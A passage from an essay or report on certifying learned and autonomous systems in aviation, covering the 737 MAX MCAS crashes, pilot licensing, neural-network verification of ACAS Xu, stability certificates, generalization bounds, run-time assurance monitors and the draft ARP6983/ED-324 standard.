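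Downer's argument suggests an approach to AI that doesn't require anyone to understand the weights. A developer could freeze a design, use it first where failures do little harm, investigate every failure, and change as little as possible between versions. Competition makes this hard. Downer thinks aviation managed it because manufacturers were willing to delay profitable innovations, sometimes for decades.

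### MCAS on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 entered service in 1968, according to The TRIZ Journal, and Boeing has enlarged it and given it new engines several times since. The 737 MAX's engines were bigger than its predecessor's and sat higher and farther forward. When the nose was very high, the engine casings produced extra lift, which made the controls feel lighter when certification rules require them to feel heavier. Boeing corrected this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

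MCAS worked only when the pilot was flying by hand, so it was not part of the autopilot. But it moved a powerful control surface without a pilot's command, and it followed a few simple rules:

1. Read the angle of attack from one of the airplane's two sensors.
2. If the reading is too high, the flaps are up and the autopilot is off, turn the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees.
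3. Stop if the pilot presses the trim switches, which also turn the stabilizer.
4. Five seconds after the pilot lets go of the switches, start again if the reading is still too high.

A full push moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, which takes about 9 seconds. If the sensor is accurate, the reading falls as the nose comes down, and MCAS stops. If the sensor is stuck at a high value, the reading never falls, so MCAS pushes again. If the pilot trims back 1.5 degrees after every push, each cycle leaves the stabilizer one degree further nose-down, for a total of four degrees after four cycles. Anyone who asked what MCAS would do with a faulty sensor could have worked this out on paper.

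In an early version, MCAS also required a high reading from an accelerometer and could move the stabilizer only 0.6 degrees. Boeing then extended it to lower speeds. The stabilizer has less effect at those speeds, so engineers raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. They also dropped the accelerometer condition, because an airplane can approach a stall at low speed without unusual acceleration.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure rather than a catastrophic one. The rules allow a major failure to occur at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour instead of 10⁻⁹, and allow a single faulty part to cause it. Boeing chose this class because it assumed that pilots would notice the movement and counteract it with the control column and the trim switches. When Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator,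 it moved the stabilizer but left out the other effects of a false angle-of-attack reading, which in a real airplane include a stall warning and disagreement between the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays.

On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. The flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain trimmed it back up more than 20 times. He then handed over to the copilot, whose corrections were shorter, and the airplane dived into the Java Sea with 189 people aboard. The day before, a different crew had faced the same fault in the same airplane. With an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they switched off power to the stabilizer motor and flew on to their destination.

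Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. After the crash it told airlines how to respond, and an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life if the software wasn't changed. The FAA let the airplane keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did cut the power to the stabilizer motor, but the airplane was flying too fast for them to turn the stabilizer by hand. They switched the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the crash killed 157 people.

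The system clearly met the first of the three conditions, an analyzable control law. It met the second, a bounded task, only nominally, because Boeing limited the size of each push but not the number of pushes. It failed the third, a known environment, most plainly. Boeing assumed that pilots would react promptly amid several alarms and that the sensor would read correctly, although the Amsterdam crash had already shown the danger of a false reading.

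Supporters of the three-condition argument can fairly reply that they never claimed analysis was sufficient, and that MCAS did not meet their other two conditions. But if they decide after every crash that the environment must not have been known, the argument can never be proved wrong, so they need a way to judge this beforehand. For MCAS, an engineer could have asked which sensors and human reactions the safety case depended on, and whether anyone had tested them together.

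Boeing's correction had little to do with analyzability either. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree by too much. It pushes the nose down only once for each high reading, and never so hard that a pilot can't overcome it by pulling on the control column. The one-push limit made the task bounded again. The other two changes, adding a redundant sensor and ensuring that the pilot can always overpower the system, are safeguards that the three-condition argument leaves out.

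The 737 MAX is also awkward for Downer, because it was a modest revision of an airplane with half a century of service, which is what he recommends. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer attributes the two crashes to avoidable design shortcomings and to a company that was losing its engineering culture. He concedes in the same piece that regulators can't precisely define a "light modification" and must rely on manufacturers' judgment. A design can be stable in almost every respect and still contain one new function that invalidates its service record.

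Under Boeing's safety case, pilots also took the blame when they failed to do what Boeing had assumed they would. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, a Data & Society paper on accountability in automated aviation, proposes that debates about liability for autonomous systems should reflect the role of designers and engineers. This matters for the reply about early autopilots, because keeping a pilot as the safeguard makes a system safer only if the designer has checked that a real pilot can do the job.

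### Human pilots as a counterexample

Pilots acquire their skill by training and can't fully explain how they use it. They can also handle an open-ended range of tasks, from reading a weather chart to calming a frightened passenger. In the argument's terms, their skill is learned, opaque and general-purpose, yet aviation trusts them with hundreds of lives.

Aviation also licenses human pilots, on evidence that no engineer would accept for an autopilot. In the United States an airline pilot normally needs 1,500 hours of flying experience, a written exam, a flight test, a medical certificate and a rating for the type of airplane. Pilots then return for regular checks, and every airliner has at least two pilots. *How might Driver Licensing and Vehicle Registration evolve* (2022) reports that pilots now spend many hours a year in simulators practicing for failures of the automation. *Certifying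 an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* describes the same contrast in the US Navy, which clears its aircraft through an engineering process but qualifies its pilots through what is "largely a trust process", because a commanding officer has to trust pilots' decisions when something unusual happens.

As a reliability test, 1,500 hours is almost worthless. A pilot who gets through them without an accident has shown, with 95 percent confidence, only that the accident rate is below

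ln(20) / 1,500 ≈ 0.002 per hour

or one in 500 hours. Airline flying would be impossible at that rate.

Unless airline travel is itself unjustified, human pilots refute the strong reading of the argument, which held that nobody can justify giving dangerous authority to anything that lacks the three conditions. The reply that people never chose pilots over a safer alternative does little to rescue it, because authorities still license pilots today and have good reasons to. Those reasons must be something other than the three conditions, and there are four plausible candidates.

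Pilot examinations work partly because people resemble each other. An examiner who watches a candidate handle a 15-knot crosswind can assume that a 12-knot crosswind will be no problem. Examiners also leave out abilities they can take for granted in a person, which software has only if somebody provides them. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) gives several examples: a pilot knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, senses from an odd vibration that something is wrong, and would notice if a wing came off. In one real case, an engine exploded and set off a long series of seemingly unrelated alerts, and the pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely.

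Pilots also make different mistakes from one another. If each of two pilots overlooks a certain kind of problem one time in 100, and they do so independently, both overlook it one time in 10,000. Two copies of the same program overlook it together, so the second copy adds no protection. Real pilots are less independent than this because they train together and look at the same instruments.

The difference between individuals and copies also affects the risk to a whole fleet. Suppose a rare kind of wind occurs on one flight in a million, and one pilot in 100 would crash in it. With 40 million flights a year, there will be an average of 0.4 crashes a year, or one every two and a half years. Now suppose that the same software flies every airplane and has a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw that makes it crash in such a wind. The expected number of crashes is the same, but there is a 99 percent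 chance of none and a 1 percent chance of 40 a year until somebody grounds the fleet. A safety target written as an average doesn't distinguish between these situations.

Identical copies also have an advantage, which Vertical's *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems* describes. Once engineers have corrected the software, it won't make the same mistake again, whereas each new generation of pilots has to learn the same lesson from the beginning. That advantage depends on certifying corrections quickly, and certification often takes years.

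The pilot's personal stake is a weaker reason. Passengers find it reassuring that pilots share their risk, but in March 2015 a Germanwings copilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew an Airbus A320 into a mountainside, killing all 150 people aboard. Self-preservation also doesn't prevent honest mistakes. Software has no stake in the flight, but it doesn't get tired or proud, and *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* suggests that certifiers could skip the psychological traits they worry about in people.

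The strongest reason is probably that aviation has more than a century of experience with how people fail. Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* credits accident investigation with part of the dramatic improvement in air safety, and many of the lessons from those investigations concern people. Pilots misread instruments, skip steps when interrupted, and hesitate to contradict a captain. Airlines have responded with standard cockpit layouts, checklists, and training that teaches copilots to speak up. In Downer's terms, the human being is the most stable design in aviation, with the longest service record, so even a newly trained pilot is an example of an established design.

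Pilot licensing is a poor precedent for certifying a new kind of AI system. The 1,500 hours and the exams are adequate because humans are already familiar, so they only have to confirm that the candidate is competent. For a system that nobody is familiar with, the same exams would have to provide much more of the evidence.

### Proposals to license autonomous systems

Several researchers have nevertheless proposed licensing autonomous systems much as authorities license people. Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026), in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, suggest that familiar routines such as driving exams may build more trust than technical checklists. That may well be true, but it is a reason to be careful, because people who see that a machine has passed a driving test may assume it also has the judgment they would expect of a person who passed.

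*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* uses human licenses as a starting point for finding requirements. The certifier identifies what the license tests and presupposes, which laws apply and when an operator may break them, and which assumptions about the user are built into the controls. Some parts carry over easily. A simulator can test whether software makes the fine adjustments needed for a landing, and an autopilot for cruising flight can skip the landing requirements. But a written exam works for people because they can't memorize everything and have to reason. Software could store all the answers without being able to apply any of them, so the certifier has to test it in situations that require the knowledge.

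Justified exceptions are the most difficult part. Suppose a drone is about to crash and can reach an empty field only by crossing a boundary it is supposed to stay within. A sensible operator warns air traffic control and crosses it, because the drone would otherwise crash among people. Engineers may be able to verify the software's priorities if they are written explicitly. Otherwise, engineers can only stage such dilemmas and observe what the software does, which again raises the question of how far the results of a sample of tests apply to untested situations.

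In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) developed a licensing proposal for the US Air Force. An authority would license a particular system for specified missions, environments and a plan of operation. The developer would supply claims, such as that the system won't hit obstacles, each with evidence and an argument connecting the two. The license would then widen in steps. A reconnaissance drone might start with light winds over flat ground, then be allowed to fly in stronger winds or among buildings, but not both, before getting a general license.

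Tate and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses add that an authority might license only certain combinations of human and machine. A car and its driver already form such a combination, and a car fit for the road isn't automatically fit for an off-road military operation.

The gradual license that Tate and colleagues have in mind resembles a graduated driver's license, in which a novice starts with restrictions that are later loosened. The reason for loosening them is different, because a frozen program does not improve with six months of practice as a teenager does. *Should Autonomous Cars Have to Pass a Driver's Exam?* reports that Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan concluded that self-driving vehicles would not benefit from graduated licensing as people do. The gradual license is useful because the authority learns more about the system, whether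 or not the system itself improves.

Their scheme also requires much more than a pilot's exam. It includes explicit safety requirements, mathematical methods during development, a model of the intended behavior, and monitors that watch the system in operation. Such a license brings back much of the analysis and many of the limits that the comparison with pilots seemed to make unnecessary. It may also be hard to obtain. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) describes even how to write specifications for autonomous systems as unclear and underexplored.

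Human exams also have a track record that machine exams would need time to build. Authorities have records of many thousands of people who passed and can check whether they went on to fly safely. Nobody yet knows whether a machine that passes a given set of scenarios will fly safely too. A licensing authority could find out by monitoring the first licensed systems in restricted service, as long as later systems were similar enough for the results to apply to them.

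Systems that keep learning after they are licensed are even harder to certify. Tate and colleagues propose recertifying them periodically and think that testing may never end. Airlines can recheck a pilot every six or twelve months because people change slowly, and doctors and colleagues usually notice when something is wrong. To choose an interval for a learning system, an authority would need to know how much the system's behavior can change between checks.

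## Learned controllers with a narrow task

Some learned systems lack only the first of the three conditions, because nobody wrote their control law. Their task is bounded, and engineers have models of their surroundings. The best-studied example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained neural networks for an early prototype, and these networks have become a standard test for mathematical methods meant to make a network analyzable once its weights are fixed.

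### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu compares the position and speed of its own aircraft with those of an intruder and gives one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means the aircraft need not turn. The other four are left and right turns, either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second).

The designers built a probabilistic model of encounters and had a computer calculate which advisory best avoided both collisions and unnecessary alerts, rather than writing the rules for choosing themselves. They stored the answers in a table. According to Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, the table needed more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified avionics hardware. Networks trained to imitate it needed less than 3 megabytes.

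The system has 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft reach the same height. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each network also has 300 rectified linear units (ReLUs) between its inputs and outputs. These units compute max(0, …) and are off when their output is zero. The five outputs are scores for the advisories, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

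A table has a finite number of entries, but a network also produces outputs for every point between them. Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient to rule out faulty advice at untested points.

### How Reluplex checks a network

A property consists of a region of inputs and a claim about the outputs. For example, one ACAS Xu property is that the network advises a strong right turn if the intruder is near and approaching from the left. A verifier searches the region for an input that breaks the claim. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region, just as a stability calculation covers gusts that nobody has flown through.

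The ReLUs make this difficult. If an engineer knew which were on and which were off, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, could settle the question quickly. But 300 units, like 300 mode-switching rules, have far too many on-off combinations to check one by one.

A network with two units shows how a verifier can avoid checking them all:

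y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose the claim is that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Each unit's output is at most 1, so a quick estimate gives y ≤ 2, which is too loose to prove the claim. The verifier therefore splits the problem on the first unit. If that unit is on, x is positive, the second unit must be off, and y = x, which is at most 1. If the first unit is off, y = −x, which is also at most 1. This single split settles both units and proves the claim.

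Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' method, postpones splitting as long as possible. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, lets them temporarily violate the ReLU function, and repairs the violations one at a time with simplex steps. It splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. It also keeps tightening the range of each unit's possible values, which often determines whether the unit is on or off without a split. The researchers found that splitting on about 10 percent of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

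They tested ten properties on various numbers of networks, including these:

| Situation | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder directly ahead (two versions) | Never "clear of conflict" | Held in all 42 networks tested for each version |
| Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Held in 41 networks; no answer in time for 4 |
| The same | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | Failed in 35 networks; held in 1 |
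| Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right turn | Held in the one network tested |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | No answer in time |
| Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Failed in the one network tested |

The 35 failures turned out to be acceptable. The networks strongly favor repeating their previous advisory, so they may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away. The requirement was wrong, and proving that the networks met it would have been no more useful than testing them against it.

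Reluplex was also slow, taking 50 hours to check one property of one network. It used rounded arithmetic for speed, so its developers did not claim that its answers were fully guaranteed.

### From a correct answer to a safe flight

A property like those in the table concerns a single answer. For example, one property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. A network that alternated each second between advising a strong left turn and a strong right turn would satisfy it, but the aircraft would fly almost straight into the intruder, its heading swinging by 3 degrees and back. To rule this out, engineers have to include the aircraft's motion in the verification, because each turn changes the network's next inputs.

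Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analyzed this whole loop. They favored the system by assuming that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft obeyed every advisory immediately, both aircraft kept a constant speed, and the intruder flew straight. They counted a collision whenever the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

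The researchers started from the collisions and worked backward one second at a time to find which earlier positions and advisories could have led to them. To make the number of cases finite, they divided the possible positions, headings and speeds into small cells, and ran the networks as if the aircraft were always at the center of a cell. This method doesn't require analyzing the networks' internal computations.

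They usually found a collision within a minute. When they replayed these encounters with the original networks, without rounding to cells, the aircraft still collided. In one encounter, the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came within its range of ten nautical miles, but its own aircraft was too slow to get away. In another, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path, and the system turned it back.

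A third collision probably came from how the system measures direction. A few seconds before impact, the intruder's bearing passed the point directly behind the aircraft, where the measured angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, and the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Bearings just to either side of that point are almost the same direction, but the network receives them as numbers at opposite ends of the scale.

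Bak and Tran then narrowed the operating conditions to speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 590 to 710 knots) for the aircraft using the networks. They proved the version with rounded inputs safe at those speeds by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, the original networks allowed a collision. The proof doesn't cover the original networks even at the higher speeds, but a manufacturer could build the rounding into the product. The network would then behave like a large lookup table and the proof would apply to it exactly, though it would probably perform slightly worse.

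They also ran random simulations for comparison. Each batch of 1.5 million encounters at equal height produced about 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft were climbing or descending toward each other's height, only about one batch in 14 produced any. In 150 million simulated encounters at equal height, no collision occurred with the own aircraft flying faster than about 450 feet per second, but the backward analysis found one at 882.

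The analysis could serve the same purpose as a derivation for a classical control law. It found specific failures that sampling would probably miss, and it identified conditions in which a slightly modified system had none. A learned system with five inputs and a precisely defined task can therefore meet much of the first condition. The networks were an early prototype, so these results don't show that any system in service is unsafe. They also don't show that aircraft would be safer without the networks, because a system can prevent many collisions while causing a few.

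### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Verifiers have improved a great deal since Reluplex. Researchers compare them in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools. Three of them settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and found that 139 properties hold and 47 don't.

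The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, uses graphics processors to calculate upper and lower bounds on a network's outputs. When the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem, as in the example with two units. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94 percent) in the main part of the competition, but did much better on some kinds of network than on others.

| Network's job | Weights and other parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
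|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a small drone stable (with a proof function) | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Predict the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| Steer a taxiing airplane (with a picture generator) | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| Classify small images, transformer design | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
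| Classify small images into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Classify large images (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The number of units that could be either on or off across the allowed inputs matters most, because in the worst case each additional one doubles the work. Some VGGNet-16 problems allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most units fixed on or off. The transformers are tiny, but every pixel may change slightly, and they contain operations more complicated than ReLUs.

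Engineers may have to choose between a better network and one they can prove more about. The competition report includes a test of six image classifiers trained to resist small changes. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture, the verifier left about 5 percent of 60,000 checks unfinished. A wider version of one classifier was correct on 85.4 percent of ordinary pictures, compared with 83.5 percent for the narrower version. But the share of unfinished checks was 14.3 percent for the wider version, up from 6.6 percent, and the share of pictures for which the verifier could prove a correct answer fell from 66 to 60 percent.

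Verifiers are programs, and they too can give wrong answers. One tool in the main competition gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and another gave 58. The winner gave one, on a set with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

Some mistakes may also go unnoticed. One tool reported that all 200 transformer properties hold, 77 more than the winner could prove. Nobody refuted that report, but the people who assembled the set had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so even a faulty tool might not have been penalized. A safety case that used a verifier's result would need evidence about the verifier too. The competition's organizers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs, which a much simpler program could check.

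### Certificates compared with stability margins

For a learned controller, engineers would like to prove that the whole loop is stable, not only that single answers are reasonable. One way is to find a Lyapunov function, the energy-like measure that designers of adaptive controllers use. Call it V. If V is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else, and if

V(next state) < V(current state)

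holds throughout a suitable region around the desired state, disturbances that start in the region die away. A control barrier function addresses a different danger, that of crossing a limit. Suppose h is the distance between an airplane's wheels and the edge of a taxiway, and the controller guarantees that

h(one second later) ≥ 0.8 × h(now)

The airplane may get at most one meter closer to the edge in the next second when it is five meters away, and at most 20 centimeters closer when it is one meter away. Under this limit, it can keep approaching the edge without ever crossing it.

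Nobody knows a suitable V or h for most learned controllers, so researchers train a second network to calculate one. A verifier then checks the condition over the whole region. If the verifier finds a state where the condition fails, the researchers can add that state to the training examples and try again. In the 2026 competition, two tools settled all 80 questions about a Lyapunov function for a small drone. The condition held in 68 and failed in 12. In a separate set that includes barrier-like conditions for systems with two to six state variables, three tools settled all 12 problems, and half of the certificates failed.

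A certificate can show how small a disturbance must be for the airplane to recover despite the actuator's rate limit, which the margins of the bank-angle hold did not show. When the model used for the certificate includes the rate limit, the certified region shows which disturbances are small enough.

Unlike a margin, an ordinary certificate doesn't show how much model error the controller can tolerate. To get something similar, an engineer could have the verifier check that V shrinks for every aileron strength between half and twice the modeled value. That adds a variable to the problem, and an uncertain delay adds more, because the state must then include earlier commands. The competition's problems have at most six state variables. The bank-angle hold has three, so it would fit comfortably, but a model of a whole airliner with flexible wings and many actuators would not.

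The model also needs checking, as it does for a classical control loop. In the drone problem, researchers modeled the drone's motion with a small neural network trained to approximate the real equations, which kept the calculation simple for the verifiers. The proof applies to this approximation, so somebody still has to show that the real drone behaves closely enough like it.

One practical advantage of certificates is that a computer may be able to repeat the proof overnight after a manufacturer retrains a network, whereas nobody can repeat the flight hours that quickly. If the new proof succeeds, it is as strong as the old one. This works only for properties that somebody can write as an equation.

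### Learned perception

A network that finds a runway in a camera image receives perhaps a million brightness values. Nobody can write down which combinations of those values amount to a runway, and if somebody could, an ordinary program could do the job.

Verifiers can only partly get around this. They can prove that small changes to a particular picture won't change the network's answer, but the changes are often very small. One set of problems in the 2026 competition involves a camera that moves by about a hundredth of a millimeter. Such proofs are little evidence of how the network behaves when there is snow on the ground.

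For the taxiing problem in the table, researchers attached the controller to a second network that generates camera pictures from the airplane's position, its heading and two numbers describing the scene's appearance. This turns a question about pixels into one about position and heading, and nine tools solved all 60 problems. But the proofs cover only pictures that the second network can generate, which may leave out things like puddles.

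It is usually easier to define when the aircraft is safe than to define the images its network must interpret. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) counts a taxiing airplane as safe while its true distance from the centerline is less than two meters, whatever the network reports. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) derives requirements for the learned component from such goals. For example, if the steering keeps the estimated distance below half a meter, the estimate can be wrong by up to 1.5 meters and the airplane will still be safe. Engineers can measure that error in tests, but they need statistics to judge how often it will exceed the limit in service.

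**Generalization bounds.** A generalization bound limits how much worse a network may do on new pictures than on the ones engineers have seen. For n independent test pictures that played no part in training, a common bound with 95 percent confidence is

true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln 20 / 2n)

With 100,000 pictures, the last term is about 0.4 percentage points. If the network makes no errors on them, the formula for failure-free tests, ln(20)/n, gives a tighter upper bound on the error rate, about 0.003 percent. At ten pictures per second, that still allows about one error an hour.

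A useful bound based on the training pictures alone is much harder to get, because training may have fitted the network to them. A simple version replaces ln 20 with ln(20N), where N is the number of different networks that training could have produced. For a million weights of 32 bits each, ln N is about 22 million. With 100,000 training pictures, the upper bound on the error rate is then 1,050 percentage points above the rate in training, which is useless. Theorists have found better bounds for some networks, but separate test data usually provide stronger evidence.

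Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA asks applicants for quantifiable generalization bounds, typically supported by both theory and extensive testing.

**Data coverage.** Even a good bound is valid only if the test pictures come from the same mix of conditions as the pictures in service. Suppose engineers list ten factors that affect how a runway looks, such as rain, the height of the sun and the wear of the paint, and divide each into three levels. That gives 59,049 combinations (3¹⁰), so a test set of 100,000 pictures averages fewer than two per combination. Engineers can instead cover every pair of levels from different factors, of which there are only 405, but they then assume that no danger depends on three or more factors together. They also have to identify every relevant factor beforehand. Radio-beam models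 have the same weakness, but they describe a signal that people designed and maintain to a standard, while nobody controls everything that might appear in front of a camera.

**Correlated errors.** Pictures taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so they provide much less evidence than separate pictures would. If each approach contributes m pictures and the correlation between errors in the same approach is ρ, n pictures are worth roughly

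n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose a test airplane flies 1,000 approaches and records 600 pictures in each. With a correlation of 0.5, the 600,000 pictures are worth about 2,000. If the network made no errors, the upper limit on its error rate is then about 0.15 percent instead of 0.0005 percent, a difference of a factor of 300.

Correlation between errors also matters in flight. If a network misses the runway in one picture out of 100 and the errors are independent, the probability that it misses ten in a row is 10⁻²⁰, so averaging over a second would remove practically every error. But if it misses the runway because the sun is low and the pavement is wet, it will keep missing it as long as those conditions last. A second network trained on the same pictures will probably have trouble at the same moment, so a different kind of sensor would help more.

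### Run-time assurance

If engineers can't prove enough about a network, they can restrict what it is able to do. ASTM International, a standards organization, has a standard for this called F3269, on bounding the flight behavior of unmanned aircraft that contain complex functions. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) cites its editions of 2017 and 2021. The approach, known as run-time assurance, works roughly like this:

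1. The network proposes a command, such as a steering angle.
2. A monitor, which engineers have written and verified in the conventional way, measures the airplane's state with trusted sensors.
3. The monitor calculates whether a simple, verified fallback could still keep the airplane within its limits if the network stayed in control for one more cycle.
4. If so, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise it gives control to the fallback.
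5. The fallback brings the airplane to a safe state.

Consider a taxiing airplane that may stray up to 5 meters from the centerline and whose fallback is to brake. It rolls at 10 meters per second, points up to 5 degrees off course and slows by 2 meters per second every second. If the system takes half a second to react, the airplane covers 5 meters before it starts to brake and 25 meters while braking. During that time it drifts sideways by

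30 × sin 5° ≈ 2.6 meters

If the monitor's position measurement can be wrong by half a meter, the monitor has to switch to the fallback when the airplane appears to be 1.9 meters off the centerline. At 20 meters per second the airplane would drift 9.6 meters, so no switching point would be early enough. Above about 13 meters per second, this fallback can't guarantee safety even from the centerline, so the monitor also has to limit the speed.

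Darren Cofer and colleagues demonstrated run-time assurance on a taxiing system that steers with a neural network and a camera. Their architecture was based on F3269 and used several different monitors. The system remained safe when the network had defects. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites this work and a flight test in which Cofer and others put run-time assurance around a collision-avoidance network. The title refers to another difficulty, choosing when to switch away from the network. A cautious monitor keeps interrupting a network that is doing well, and people may then want to turn the monitor off, as evaluators of the Gripen wanted to remove its nuisance warning.

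A less intrusive version changes the network's command as little as possible instead of replacing the controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) introduces these "safety filters". Under the taxiway rule above, if the airplane is 5 meters from the edge and the network's command would bring it 1.5 meters closer in the next second, the filter adjusts the command so that the airplane moves only 1 meter closer. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies control barrier functions of this kind to the VISTA F-16, a research version of the fighter.

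Run-time assurance greatly reduces the evidence needed about the network itself. Suppose the network would take the airplane out of its limits once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and fallback fail to prevent this one time in 10,000. If these failures are independent, the airplane leaves its limits once in 10 million hours. Ordinary testing can establish the network's failure rate. Most of the required reliability comes from the monitor and fallback, which engineers can analyze. The first condition of the argument therefore still applies, but to a smaller part of the system.

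The monitor loses its independence if it gets the airplane's position from the network's camera estimate, because an error in that estimate then affects both the monitor and the steering. It needs a separate source, such as satellite navigation, that doesn't fail in the same conditions as the camera. If that source were accurate and always available, the airplane wouldn't need the network. But a monitor can work with a coarser measurement than the steering needs, and if the measurement disappears, the airplane can stop.

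Stopping is an unusually good fallback, but an airplane in flight can't stop. A landing system can go around, at least until it is too close to the ground. In collision avoidance, no single action is safe in every encounter. If the monitor rejects a left turn, flying straight on may be just as dangerous. The monitor could predict the result of each of the five advisories and choose a safe one, but it would then be a second collision-avoidance system, with the same need for evidence as the first. Switching between controllers can also create hazards, for instance if control passes back and forth in the middle of a turn. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) applies a hazard-analysis method to the combined system.

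Some tasks lack one of the two requirements. A network that interprets an air traffic controller's spoken instructions can fall back on asking the controller to repeat them, but no instrument can measure whether its interpretation is correct. If a network keeps a badly damaged airplane flying, ordinary sensors can measure whether it is succeeding, but there may be no verified control law to switch to, because nobody has a model of the damaged airplane.

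A network might have to pick a field for an emergency landing after an airplane's only engine has failed. No sensor on board can measure whether the ground is firm enough for the wheels, and the gliding airplane can't wait for a better answer. A conventional program can exclude fields that are out of reach or too short on the map, but designers have to rely on evidence about the network itself for its choice among the remaining fields.

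## What aviation authorities are prepared to approve

Aviation regulators are prepared to approve some learned systems that have no analyzable control law. They still expect a bounded task and a known environment, and they want applicants to describe both in more detail than the maker of a conventional autopilot would. They propose to accept evidence about the training data, the training process and the network's measured performance in place of the control law, but only if the harm from a failure would be limited. Most of these rules are still drafts.

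### The traceability gap

In 2019 two aviation standards organizations, the American SAE International and the European EUROCAE, formed a joint committee on AI called G-34/WG-114. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation the committee gave to the FAA, lists three ways machine learning departs from the engineering that existing standards assume.

In conventional software development, engineers work from knowledge they have written down as requirements and models. They design software that other people can understand and audit, with source code that traces back to functional requirements. In machine learning, data replace much of the written knowledge, and the machine produces a complex low-level design that people can't directly understand or trace to functional requirements.

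In a wing leveler, one line of the low-level design is "multiply the roll rate by k₂", which is there to keep the wings from overshooting level. In a runway detector, one line might be "weight 48,113 equals −0.037". Training spreads the ability to find runways in rain across many weights, and the same weights help find runways at dusk, so a reviewer can't pick out the weights for rain and check them.

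The committee's complaint is that nobody can trace a network's design to a need, whereas the three-condition argument is that nobody can derive its behavior from equations. Plenty of conventional software can't be analyzed that way either. The program with 300 documented mode-switching rules has too many combinations to check, but its developers could still seek approval at level A, because a reviewer can compare each rule with its requirement. Regulators have in effect accepted either a mathematical derivation or a documented design that people can review as grounds for trusting untested behavior, and a large network usually has neither.

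### The draft standard

The committee has written a draft standard, which SAE numbers ARP6983 and EUROCAE numbers ED-324. As the committee presented it in August 2025, the first issue covers only non-adaptive models trained by supervised learning, meaning from examples labelled with the right answer. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, has to wait for a second issue.

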